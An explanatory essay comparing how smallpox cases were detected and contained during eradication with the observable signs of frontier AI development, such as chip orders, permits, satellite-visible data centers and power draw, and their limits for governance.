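# Observable signs of frontier AI development compared with smallpox's visible cases

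## The comparison between smallpox cases and AI development

Smallpox was a contagious disease caused by the variola virus. It killed up to 30% of the people who caught it and is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980; both dates come from WHO's overview page *Smallpox*.

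Health workers could find smallpox cases because most patients had a distinctive rash that villagers recognized on sight, and infected people who didn't look ill spread the virus little, if at all. Some researchers who study how governments might restrain dangerous artificial intelligence hope that its development will be similarly easy to detect. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, runs on specialized chips in very large buildings that are easy to spot. It is unclear whether these signs are as useful as the rash was, and whether they will last as developers learn to get more out of each chip.

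### An ordinary case of smallpox

A person who caught the virus usually felt nothing for about twelve days. *The Clinical Features of Smallpox*, the first chapter of WHO's 1988 history of eradication, by Frank Fenner and colleagues, puts this incubation period at 10 to 14 days in the great majority of cases, with extremes of 7 and 19. A sudden fever followed, typically between 38.5 and 40.5 °C, with a splitting headache and often severe backache. These symptoms were not specific to smallpox.

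The rash appeared two to four days after the fever began. *The Eruptive Stage*, a later part of the same chapter, describes how it started as a few small spots on the face, especially the forehead, and usually reached every part of the body within 24 hours. It was densest on the face and limbs. The spots filled with fluid, turned into hard pustules by about the seventh day and then scabbed over. Sores had formed in the mouth and throat about a day before the rash appeared. They broke open and released large amounts of virus into the saliva, and were the main source of infection for other people. Patients therefore became most contagious at almost the same time as the disease became unmistakable.

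The table below follows CDC's *Signs and Symptoms of Smallpox*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Stage | Usual length | What an onlooker could see | Contagious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubation | 10–14 days | Nothing | No |
| Fever | 2–4 days | A very sick person | Sometimes |
| Early rash | About 4 days | Spots, then fluid-filled sores | Yes, at its peak |
| Pustules and scabs | About 10 days | Hard pustules, then crusts | Yes |
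| Scabs falling off | About 6 days | Scabs and fresh scars | Yes |

Authorities disagree slightly about the second row. WHO dates infectiousness from the start of the fever, while *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, another chapter of the history by Fenner and colleagues, states that only patients with a rash passed the virus on. The difference is a few days at most, when patients were usually too sick to go about their normal lives.

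Surveillance-containment took advantage of this timetable. Health workers actively searched for cases, isolated each patient, traced and vaccinated the patient's contacts, and then vaccinated the contacts of those contacts. Lane (2006) explains in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* that this worked because the vaccine could still prevent the disease in someone exposed up to about three days earlier. The disease also spread slowly, with 10 to 14 days between one generation of cases and the next.

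In the last natural case of smallpox, a contact-tracing mistake was recoverable because the overlooked infection became visible. Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca, spent no more than 15 minutes in a car with two infected children. The contact tracers missed him, and ten days later he fell ill. Works in Progress' *Pandemic prevention as fire-fighting* (2022) reports that after his case came to the eradication team's attention, vaccinators reached 54,777 people in two weeks, and house-to-house searches that continued into 1979 found no further cases.

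### How a frontier AI model comes about

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output, in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model predicts a huge body of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

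Both stages consist of arithmetic, and researchers measure the amount in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The total that goes into a model is its training compute, and to a first approximation

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training.

The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less, so a leading model doesn't always need that much compute.

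An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 8,000 years on one chip or about a month on 100,000 chips.

The chips are therefore housed in a data center, a building or group of buildings that also contains their power supply and cooling. The 100,000 chips in the example match the leading site of mid-2024, and the largest sites have since grown far beyond that, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group, finds and measures these sites using satellite images and building permits. Cooling equipment is especially useful for this, because chips packed this densely overheat without rows of massive chillers. The visible signs of AI development, meaning anything an outsider can observe that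 indicates a large project, are the buildings, the electricity they draw, and the purchases of chips to fill them.

Before the final training run, developers use their chips for many experiments to find better methods. The 2026 forum post *My picture of the present in AI* counts the computing power for these experiments separately from the scaling-up of training. A compute threshold, a rule that applies to single training runs above a certain size, may not cover a long series of small ones. Outsiders also have trouble telling how a company divides its chips between experiments and final training runs. Epoch AI estimates chip totals for the biggest developers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to publish how it divides its own chips.

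Inference, which follows training, means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers train the largest models in a few large facilities. Inference, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, consists of many small transactions spread across many providers and users, so inspectors have no obvious place to monitor it. A finished model is also easy to copy. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody has a reliable way to verify that a developer has deleted them all. For reasons like these, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats training as much easier to restrain than inference.

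The comparison with smallpox is difficult because of algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little compute a given capability needs. Researchers keep finding better methods, so a model as good as last year's takes fewer operations to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates from models' scores on many different tests that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a sixth as much in a year and a thirty-sixth in two. Training that now takes a month on 100,000 chips would then take a month on about 2,800.

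That is an average, and it may not hold for every capability or continue. Leading developers have also used the gains mostly to build better models, so their data centers have kept growing. But the compute needed for any fixed level of capability falls, and danger presumably depends on capability rather than the number of chips used.

### Two tests for a visible sign

Doctors judge a diagnostic sign by its sensitivity, the share of true cases that show the sign, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who do not show it. A sign can do well on either measure and badly on the other, and smallpox has examples of both.

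Fever was an almost perfectly sensitive sign of smallpox. All 6,942 patients in a series of smallpox hospital cases from Madras, which Fenner and colleagues use throughout their clinical chapter, had a fever. But fever was close to useless on its own, because malaria, influenza and dozens of other illnesses also cause it. A team that isolated everyone with a fever would have isolated many people who didn't have smallpox.

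The smallpox rash missed some infections but was a highly specific sign of the disease. The ordinary form, with its raised pustules, accounted for over 85% of cases, according to CDC's *Clinical Signs and Symptoms of Smallpox*, and most of the rarer forms also marked the skin. The rash could still be mistaken for another disease, especially in vaccinated people, whose milder rash could look like chickenpox. Hospital figures overstate how often infected people developed a rash, because those with silent infections, which had no recognizable symptoms, had little reason to go to a hospital. The share of infections that were silent mattered less for controlling smallpox than θ (theta), the share of transmission that happened before symptoms or from people who never had any.

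For AI development, the sensitivity test is whether every dangerous project shows a sign. A project is dangerous here if it could produce a model capable of catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intends that harm. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls models with dangerous capabilities "hidden" if they go unreported or unregistered, or if regulators otherwise overlook them. Some hidden models would break no rule because they would fall below the compute threshold for reporting, which the paper gives as 10²⁶ FLOP for the United States at the time.

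Timing also matters in this test, because a sign that appears too late counts as a miss. Data centers compare fairly well with the smallpox rash here. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, so the sign can appear long before the danger, whereas the rash appeared just as the patient became most infectious. Data centers lose this advantage once training ends, because the model's weights can then be copied and moved elsewhere, while the rash stayed with the patient for as long as the patient could infect anyone.

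A sign is specific if it distinguishes dangerous projects from harmless ones. By this measure, a data center is more like a fever than like the smallpox rash. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest serves other companies and purposes, and much of what the frontier developers run is ordinary inference for customers. Suppose that inspectors could see 500 large data centers and that five of them hosted a dangerous project. If size were the only sign, the inspectors would flag all 500 and be right 1% of the time.

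The visible sign of smallpox was also more stable than the signs of AI development. In their 1988 description of smallpox, Fenner and colleagues still recommended a British physician's 1908 book as the best account of what the disease looked like. The rash had not changed in eighty years. The number of chips required for a given capability changes every year, so any figure for the sensitivity of an AI sign needs a date.

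### Two literatures and three views

Nobody appears to have developed this comparison at length in print. Writers on AI governance more often compare AI to nuclear weapons, as the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) confirms. The review lists AI's "digital and difficult-to-detect nature" among the differences that scholars see between the two technologies. *Beyond Training* instead draws on the monitoring of bank transfers, of medicines after they reach the market, and of aviation accidents and near misses. Accounts of smallpox explain its eradication without reference to computing. A typical one, Open University's *Public health approaches to infectious disease*, lists the immediately visible lesions and the absence of an "asymptomatic or carrier state" alongside the stable virus and the heat-resistant vaccine.

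The comparison draws on two separate literatures and applies only to finding cases. AI development does not spread by infection from one data center to another, and there is no equivalent of a vaccine for nearby laboratories.

Within the literature on AI, three views bear on it:

- Frontier development is too large to hide, because it depends on physical equipment and enormous resources, a position that Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.
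- Gains in efficiency will bring dangerous capabilities within reach of projects too small to detect, so that thresholds on training compute lose their effect over time, which is one of the routes to lost control in *The Closing Window*.
- Outsiders can see the buildings but not what the chips inside are doing, a difficulty that Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a treaty to halt such work.

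The first two views conflict over sensitivity, and the third is a complaint about specificity. Much of the conflict is over the factual questions of how much computing power someone could hide and whether that amount would be enough to do serious harm.

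## How visible cases made smallpox containable, and how cases were still missed

Many people caught the smallpox virus without developing a rash, especially vaccinated people, although short accounts of eradication, including the Open University's, often state that the disease had no asymptomatic form. The rash was still a good guide for health workers, because people without one rarely seem to have infected anybody else. A bigger problem was that health workers often never learned of patients who had an obvious rash. Official figures left out nearly all cases until governments sent people out to look for them.

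### Infections without a rash

The clearest evidence of silent infections comes from West Pakistan, now Pakistan, where Heiner and colleagues (1971) studied villages that had smallpox in 1968 and 1969. Among people who shared a household or compound with a patient, 68.8% of the unvaccinated and 3.2% of the vaccinated developed recognizable smallpox. The researchers tested the blood of 143 contacts who had stayed healthy and had last been vaccinated at least nine months earlier. The test measured antibodies that stay high for only a fairly short time after infection or vaccination, so a high level suggested a recent smallpox infection.

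High levels appeared in 54.5% of the healthy contacts, but only 6.5% of 62 vaccinated people from the same villages who had not been so close to a patient. Earlier vaccinations can't explain the gap, because the figure was 8.1% among people vaccinated every year and 10% among those last vaccinated at least five years before. If about 6.5% of the healthy contacts would have tested positive anyway, then nearly half of those contacts had caught the virus without anyone noticing. That is roughly 15 silent infections for every visible case among vaccinated contacts.

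Some of these people had probably been slightly ill. Because the researchers tested them afterwards, the total is likely to include people who had a handful of spots and people who had variola sine eruptione (smallpox without a rash). The latter was a sudden fever of about 39 °C, with a headache and sometimes backache, in vaccinated people who had been near a patient, and it passed within about two days. Where malaria was common, such a fever would have drawn little attention, and only a laboratory test could show that smallpox was the cause.

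The rash was therefore a poor sign of infection among vaccinated people. But to control the disease, health workers mainly needed the rash to show who was spreading it.

### Whether silent infections spread

The rash seems to have been a very good sign of who was contagious. According to the epidemiology chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the WHO history by Fenner and colleagues, investigators could trace the vast majority of cases to face-to-face contact with someone who was visibly ill, usually in the first week of the rash. A study in rural Pakistan found no evidence of significant spread during the fever before the rash. People with silent infections presumably had few or none of the mouth and throat sores that made patients contagious, which may help explain why visibly ill people caused most cases.

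The main evidence that people without visible smallpox might have spread it comes from laboratory work by Sarkar and colleagues in the 1970s. They found smallpox virus in the throats of about 10% of patients' household contacts, and only about a tenth of these carriers went on to develop smallpox. They warned against assuming too readily that such carriers did not spread the disease. But a detectable amount of virus is not necessarily enough to infect anyone, and they did not show that the carriers had infected anyone.

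Fenner and colleagues accepted that carriers might occasionally have infected someone, which could account for a few cases with oddly short or long incubation periods. Their best argument that this was rare is that eradication worked. If many cases had come from people who looked healthy, finding and isolating the visible ones would have been much less effective in countries as crowded as India and Bangladesh. *Lessons and Benefits*, the last chapter of the same history, states flatly that people with silent infections did not transmit the disease. The more cautious claim is easier to defend, because in a village with several obvious patients, an investigator tracing a new case would usually find a visible patient, whether or not that patient was the source.

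Mild cases are better documented. Vaccinated people who did get a rash usually had fewer sores and gave off less virus. In one set of Pakistani villages, unvaccinated patients infected 83 of their 390 household contacts (21.3%), while vaccinated patients infected 3 of 52 (5.8%). Part of that difference arose because 48 of those 52 contacts were also vaccinated. Among vaccinated contacts alone, the rate was 5.5% for those exposed to unvaccinated patients and 2.1%, or one person, for those exposed to vaccinated patients.

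People with mild smallpox could still infect many others because they felt well enough to go out. In Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak, two people with unrecognized mild cases infected 11 and 16 others. Variola minor, a less deadly form of smallpox, spread in the same way on a larger scale. Its patients were often still walking around when they were most infectious, which partly explains why it persisted in Brazil, Britain and the United States after the severe form had gone.

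### How much hidden transmission a control programme can tolerate

In 2003 health authorities stopped an epidemic of SARS, a lung disease caused by a new coronavirus, without a vaccine or an effective treatment. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) worked out when this is possible. They studied two simple measures: isolating people who have symptoms, and tracing and quarantining the people they may have infected. Both depend on somebody having recognizable symptoms.

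Their model describes an infected person with two curves. The first, β(τ), is how infectious the person is at time τ after catching the disease. The second, S(τ), is the probability that the person has not yet developed symptoms. If some people never develop any, S(τ) levels off above zero. R0, the average number of people one case infects where everyone is susceptible, is the total area under the first curve:

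R0 = ∫ β(τ) dτ

θ is the share of that area that comes from people without symptoms:

θ = ∫ β(τ) S(τ) dτ ÷ ∫ β(τ) dτ

Now suppose that health workers isolate people as soon as symptoms appear, and that this prevents a fraction e of the infections they would otherwise go on to cause. The average case still infects R0 × θ people before symptoms, because isolation comes too late for them. It infects another R0 × (1 − θ) × (1 − e) people afterwards, because isolation is imperfect. Added together, these give

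reproduction number with isolation = R0 × (1 − e + eθ).

The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1. With perfect isolation, e is 1 and the expression reduces to R0 × θ, so the condition becomes θ < 1/R0. This means the average infected person must infect fewer than one other person before anyone can tell they are ill.

For a disease with an R0 of 6 and a θ of 0.1, both plausible for smallpox, perfect isolation brings the reproduction number down to 0.6, so each generation of cases is 40% smaller than the one before. If isolation is only 90% effective, the reproduction number is 6 × (1 − 0.9 + 0.09), or 1.14, and the outbreak keeps growing. A hundred cases would lead to about 370 new cases ten generations later. To stop the outbreak by isolation alone, health workers would have to prevent about 93% of the infections that patients would otherwise cause after their symptoms began.

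Few programmes could manage that, so most also have to trace contacts. Tracing finds people a patient infected before being isolated, often before they can infect anyone else. In Fraser and colleagues' simulations, where isolation was more than 90% effective, tracing and quarantining contacts could reduce transmission by up to another factor of four. Smallpox teams could also vaccinate contacts, but the model doesn't include vaccination.

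Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four diseases from earlier studies. The last column of the table shows 1/R0. For perfect isolation to work without tracing, θ must be below this value.

| Disease | R0 | θ | Highest θ that perfect isolation can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | Under 11% | 25–50% |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 10–25% |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | About 5% if R0 is 21 |
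| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Over 80% | 20% if R0 is 5 |

SARS was the easiest of the four to control because patients became most infectious several days after they fell ill, which left time to isolate them. Smallpox was the second easiest. It spread more readily than SARS, and at the highest estimates of both its R0 and its share of transmission before symptoms, even perfect isolation would leave a reproduction number of 2. If contacts are also traced, the model predicts control even at the highest plausible R0, but it assumes that health workers trace every contact immediately.

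HIV spreads slowly, and its R0 may be lower than that of smallpox, but people carry the virus for years before they develop AIDS, and most transmission happens in that time. Isolating people and tracing their contacts only once they had AIDS would have done little to stop the early epidemic. Influenza has a high θ, meaning that a large share of transmission happens before or without symptoms, and its incubation period of about two days leaves almost no time to trace contacts.

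The smallpox figures come from an analysis of a single outbreak in Nigeria, with the rash counted as the first symptom. Many patients stayed in bed once the fever began, which would lower the effective θ.

These assumptions became important after the terrorist attacks of 2001, when US planners had to decide how they would respond to a deliberate release of smallpox. They could vaccinate whole populations or use ring vaccination, which means tracing and vaccinating the contacts of each case. In a 2002 modeling paper, E. H. Kaplan and colleagues strongly criticized ring vaccination. They assumed that patients became fully infectious before they had any symptoms, and Fraser and colleagues objected that this made θ unrealistically high.

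In *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, Porco, Holbrook and colleagues (2004) reached a more favorable conclusion. They simulated ten cases arriving in a population of 10,000 and counted the outbreak as contained if it stayed below 500 cases over 250 days. Ring vaccination usually contained the outbreak if health workers could find 95% of household contacts and 80% of contacts from work or social life, even if they found no casual contacts. Those rates may be realistic for a small outbreak in a modern city. When San Francisco's health department investigated 13 cases of meningococcal disease, it reached all 62 household contacts and 32 of the 38 from work or social life.

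### Delay and misdiagnosis

θ depends on how quickly people act as well as on biology. To allow for delay, Fraser and colleagues replace the probability that a person has no symptoms yet with the probability that nobody has isolated them yet. θ then becomes the share of transmission that happens before isolation, and any delay increases it. In the earlier example, if health workers isolate every patient perfectly but only after 30% of transmission has happened, the reproduction number is 6 × 0.3, or 1.8, and the outbreak grows.

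If nobody reports a patient, all transmission from that patient counts toward θ. A man covered in pustules whose family hides him has the same effect on the calculation as a man who spreads the disease while looking healthy. Similarly, the visibility of a data center that anyone could photograph would do little to help AI regulators if nobody told them about it.

Outbreaks in rich countries show how much early recognition helped contain smallpox. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945, most of which began with a traveler from a country where smallpox was common. The median outbreak had 3 cases when doctors correctly diagnosed the first patient and 27.5 when they didn't. The difference was greatest in outbreaks that spread mainly in hospitals, where the first patient infected a median of 15 people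 if unrecognized and 3 if recognized.

When doctors missed smallpox, it was nearly always because the disease looked unusual. They recognized the first patient's smallpox in all 9 outbreaks where it looked typical, but in only 3 of the 13 where it was unusually mild or had an odd rash. They also missed 4 of 6 patients with hemorrhagic smallpox, a usually fatal form that caused bleeding internally or under the skin.

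Unusual forms of smallpox seem to have led to larger outbreaks mainly because doctors failed to recognize them, not because they were more contagious. Mild cases generally gave off less virus, and Bhatnagar and colleagues found that most outbreaks stayed below ten cases when doctors identified the first patient, whichever form the disease took. The exact medians are less reliable, because only 30 of the outbreaks had detailed records and these tended to be the larger ones.

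Even a short delay in recognizing smallpox could let it spread through a hospital. In January 1970 an electrician who had just returned from Karachi entered a general hospital in Meschede, West Germany, with suspected typhoid. Staff kept him in a room in the isolation ward. His rash appeared three days later, and it took another two days to confirm smallpox and move him elsewhere. By then he had infected 17 people on all three floors, and they infected two more. He had a severe cough, and the heating created strong air currents that carried the virus through the building.

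All 30 well-documented outbreaks ended, generally through isolation and ring vaccination. They occurred in countries that had plenty of doctors and only occasional cases. Where smallpox was common, most patients were never diagnosed.

### Visible cases that nobody reported

Countries reported 131,776 cases of smallpox to WHO in 1967, but the true number was probably between 10 and 15 million. Our World in Data's *Why are there differences between reported and estimated cases of smallpox?* (2018) quotes Fenner and colleagues' estimate that official figures captured only 1–2% of cases, and probably nearer 1% before the global programme began. WHO staff first assumed that countries were reporting about one case in 20, but found in the field that it was closer to one in 100, according to *A Chronology of Progress, 1967-1980*, a year-by-year summary in the WHO history.

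In 1967 interviewers visited every house in 132 villages in the Matlab area of East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and asked about smallpox over the previous year. *Bangladesh*, the WHO history's chapter on the country, reports that they found 119 cases in 30 outbreaks. Officials had reported 13 of those cases, or 11%. They had done somewhat better at noticing outbreaks, since the five they knew about were among the six largest and contained 54 of the 119 cases. A team that investigated those five thoroughly would have found many of the patients missing from the official count.

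Reporting had not improved by 1972, when Bangladesh recorded 10,754 cases. Severe smallpox left scars, so in 1976 researchers went around the country counting people with pockmarked faces. From this count, they estimated that the recorded cases were about a tenth of the real number. This method worked less well for variola minor, which rarely left lasting marks.

Reports were missing mainly because the system for collecting them hardly worked. In East Pakistan the job belonged to the village watchman, who was often illiterate and badly paid. His reports went by unreliable mail to a statistics office that took little interest in them, and delays of several weeks were common.

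Many of the people involved also had reasons to keep quiet. Some families in India and parts of Africa hid patients because they distrusted the local hospital or because their religion opposed vaccination. Local health workers feared that a case would look like proof they had failed to vaccinate properly. Bangladesh made this worse by holding vaccinators responsible for outbreaks in their areas and punishing them when they reported cases. A May 1972 survey of one badly affected district found that over 90% of cases had gone unreported, which Indiana University Libraries' online exhibit *Bangladesh* links to this policy. The government dropped the policy after international officials pressed it to.

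The most damaging failure to recognize smallpox happened at Salt Lake Camp near Calcutta, which held 200,000 to 300,000 refugees from the civil war in East Pakistan. Smallpox probably broke out there in November 1971, but the camp's health staff recorded the cases as chickenpox, and the state government did not allow national or WHO health staff to visit.

On 19 January 1972, an epidemiologist watching television in the United States saw what looked like smallpox in a film of a refugee camp in India. He telephoned the US Communicable Disease Center, which telephoned WHO, which contacted the Indian government. The state's director of health services denied that there were any cases, but a national official flew to Calcutta and immediately found many. Isolation and vaccination began on 23 January. By then, about 50,000 people had already left for Bangladesh, which had been free of smallpox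 for well over a year. The epidemic that followed lasted until 1975. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* attributes about 223,000 cases and more than 40,000 deaths to the failure to vaccinate refugees in the camps.

Some governments hid smallpox outbreaks. *A Chronology of Progress* names Iran from 1970 to 1972, Iraq in 1971 and 1972, and Somalia in 1976. The disease reached Iran from Afghanistan in October 1970 and caused hundreds of cases the next year. The government eventually admitted to 29 and said that all of them had come from abroad. WHO learned of the epidemic from unofficial reports, but only after the disease had spread to Iraq. From there it reached Yugoslavia in 1972, causing that country's first outbreak in 41 years.

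WHO had no power to search a country against its government's wishes, and for a year or two Iran and Iraq misled the rest of the world about smallpox, even though any villager could recognize it. Concealment on this scale didn't last long, because people kept catching the disease and eventually carried it across a border.

### Organized searches

When programmes began to search thoroughly, the number of known cases rose sharply. Ethiopia reported 722 cases in 1970. The next year a new programme with fewer than 80 staff found 26,329. In India, health workers carried out the first large village-by-village searches in the autumn of 1973. In one state that had been reporting about 500 cases a week, searchers found 10,000, according to Our World in Data. Over the last three months of the year, India found more than 30,000 cases, almost five times as many as in the same months of 1972.

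The programme chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication* describes India's national searches, each of which used more than 120,000 health workers. Each worker covered one to three villages a day, usually alone, on foot or by bicycle. They carried a plastic-covered recognition card with a photograph of a smallpox patient and asked people whether they had seen anyone with a similar rash. At first they questioned schoolchildren, watchmen, postmen and tea shop customers. Children were good informants and often knew of cases ten kilometers away. From the autumn of 1974, the workers went to every house.

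The organizers soon learned to check the searchers' work. After India's first search, supervisors reported that their staff had covered 90% of villages. Separate teams visited a sample and found the real figure was less than half. From then on, independent assessors rechecked between 5% and 20% of places after each search, and any area with coverage below 85% had to be searched again. The organizers later raised the standard to 90%, and the rechecks deliberately included the places a lazy worker was most likely to skip, such as remote villages and very poor neighborhoods.

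As smallpox became rare, organizers could not tell whether a worker who found no cases had searched well or not searched at all. They therefore asked searchers to report chickenpox and measles too. These diseases were common everywhere, so an area that reported very few of them had probably been searched poorly, and special teams went back to it.

Rewards encouraged people to report cases. Most Indian states offered 50 rupees for reporting a case at the beginning of 1974, when some workers earned 10 rupees a day or less. The reward rose to 100 rupees at the end of that year and to 1,000 in July 1975, shortly after India's last case. Some health workers avoided advertising the money because they hoped to claim it themselves. The programme solved this by paying both the person who reported a case and the health worker who investigated it. Organizers also stopped asking the people who found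 outbreaks to contain them, because the extra work had penalized workers for finding cases.

The best way to find outbreaks varied from place to place. In India, house-to-house searches found 62% of the outbreaks recorded in 1974 and 1975, while the public reported 8%. In Somalia, much of the population was nomadic, and young nomads had learned that they could make money by looking for cases. The public reported 48% of outbreaks there in 1977, and searches found 37%.

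### Why imperfect detection was enough

WHO aimed to discover 75% of outbreaks within 14 days of the first case. The next generation of patients took about that long to fall ill, so a team that arrived by then could still limit the disease's further spread. None of the last big programmes appears to have met this target over a full campaign. India reached 57% in 1974 and 1975, and Somalia reached 60% in 1977. Bangladesh came closest, at just over 70% in 1975 according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, and it eliminated smallpox that year despite missing the target.

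Part of the explanation is that many people were already immune. R0 describes a population in which everyone can catch the disease, but 81% of the people researchers examined in Matlab had a vaccination scar. If 80% of a population has had the vaccine and it protects 90% of them, only 28% can catch smallpox, and an R0 of 6 falls to an effective value of about 1.7. With a θ of 0.1, isolation would then have to prevent only about 45% of later infections to stop the outbreak, instead of 93%. Of the 30 outbreaks in Matlab, 13 never went beyond a single case.

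These averages were little help in places where vaccination had failed, such as the refugee camps, and real populations don't mix as evenly as the formula assumes. In the last years of the campaign in Asia, teams compensated with very strict containment. They listed every resident of an infected village before vaccinating, posted four guards at a patient's house and nailed all but one of its doors shut. A vaccinator stayed in the village for up to six weeks after the last case. In India, between 25% and 30% of outbreaks in 1974 still produced new cases more than 20 days after containment began, compared with 5% in 1975.

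Health workers also had more than one chance to find a chain of infection. If they missed a patient, they could still find the people that patient infected, or those infected later in the chain. This was especially important at the end of the campaign, when WHO had to show that no smallpox remained anywhere. WHO required at least two years of surveillance and searching after a country's last known case before an international commission would certify the country free of smallpox.

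At about two weeks per generation, a surviving chain of infection would have had to pass through some 52 generations in two years without anyone noticing. Even if each generation had only an independent 10% chance of being detected, the chain would have about a 0.4% chance of staying hidden that long. A government or an isolated community that hid every case would break the assumption of independence, so the searchers did not rely on official reports. They looked for pockmarks on the faces of people in remote areas, took specimens from chickenpox patients and kept registers of rumored cases. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a genuine smallpox case. Reports of rashes came in from around the world, but none turned out to be smallpox.

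## The view that frontier AI development is too large to hide

Smallpox searchers carried a photograph of the rash so that villagers knew what to look for. A large AI data center is also easy to recognize by its long building, with fans beside it or on its roof, its row of diesel generators and its electrical substation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* concludes that a project of this size would be substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. Its main example is OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which will need as much electricity as Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields when finished. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025.

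A developer who wanted to hide such a site would have to hide more than the buildings. It would also have to buy the chips, get permission to build and find a power supply, and each of these steps involves outsiders who could report it. The signs usually appear in roughly this order:

| Sign | Who can see it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chip order | Chip makers, customs officials, financial analysts | Sometimes more than a year before opening |
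| Land and permits | Local officials, and the public where files are open | Usually before or early in construction |
| Construction | Anyone with free satellite images | Usually one to two years before opening |
| Grid connection | The electricity company, and anyone with sharp images | Varies, sometimes after opening |
| Cooling equipment | Anyone with sharp satellite images | A few months before opening |
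| Heat | Anyone with thermal images | Once the chips are running |
| Power draw | The electricity company | Once the chips are running |

### From the chip order to the first day of operation

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A developer who wants tens of thousands of chips must therefore approach one of a few sellers, and Epoch AI describes long negotiations and delivery times for orders of that size.

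Outsiders can use companies' financial reports and analysts' estimates to work out roughly how many chips have been sold, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains. Identifying the buyers is harder but often possible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators who know who owns the chips may still not know where they are, but they can ask the owners.

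News of a single order can leak long before the chips arrive. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, the site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, more than a year after the news broke. The information came from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek had not confirmed it. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use the chips for inference, not training, so even a very large order may be unrelated to a new model.

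Permits are the next sign. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air. The application lists the number and power of the generators, and often includes blueprints and the owner's name. One of the data centers in Anthropic's Project Rainier planned 238 generators. Site Selection (2025), a trade magazine, describes how Business Insider's reporters mapped American data centers by requesting generator permits from public authorities. This works less well in places that don't publish such files. Generator capacity is also becoming a poorer guide to a site's total power, because many of the largest sites now have backup for only part of their power.

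Once construction starts, anyone can follow it in free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, which are taken about every three days, although clouds sometimes spoil them. Each pixel is ten meters across, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Epoch AI used images like these to find a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Its researchers had read in the New York Times that Amazon was building in the state and that some of the sites were in Madison County. They searched the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

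A finished roof on a data center is a useful warning because fitting out the inside takes months. Epoch AI assumes the data center will start operating 150 days after the roof is finished, unless it has better evidence. An observer who missed all the earlier construction would usually still have about five months' notice.

The electricity company learns of a data center early because it has to provide the connection. In July 2024 the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, published a satellite image marking the location of a planned 150-megawatt substation for Colossus, a data center belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus opened the next month, long before the substation was ready, because xAI had put gas turbines on the site. A developer can start running a data center before it has a full grid connection, but turbines large enough to power one are also visible from above.

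Cooling equipment is the hardest part of a data center to do without. A rack, or cabinet, of 72 modern Nvidia chips takes up about half a square meter of floor and draws over 100 kilowatts. That is as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. Blowing air through the room can't remove that much heat. Liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat to a water circuit, and chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors. But Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of the company's own chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

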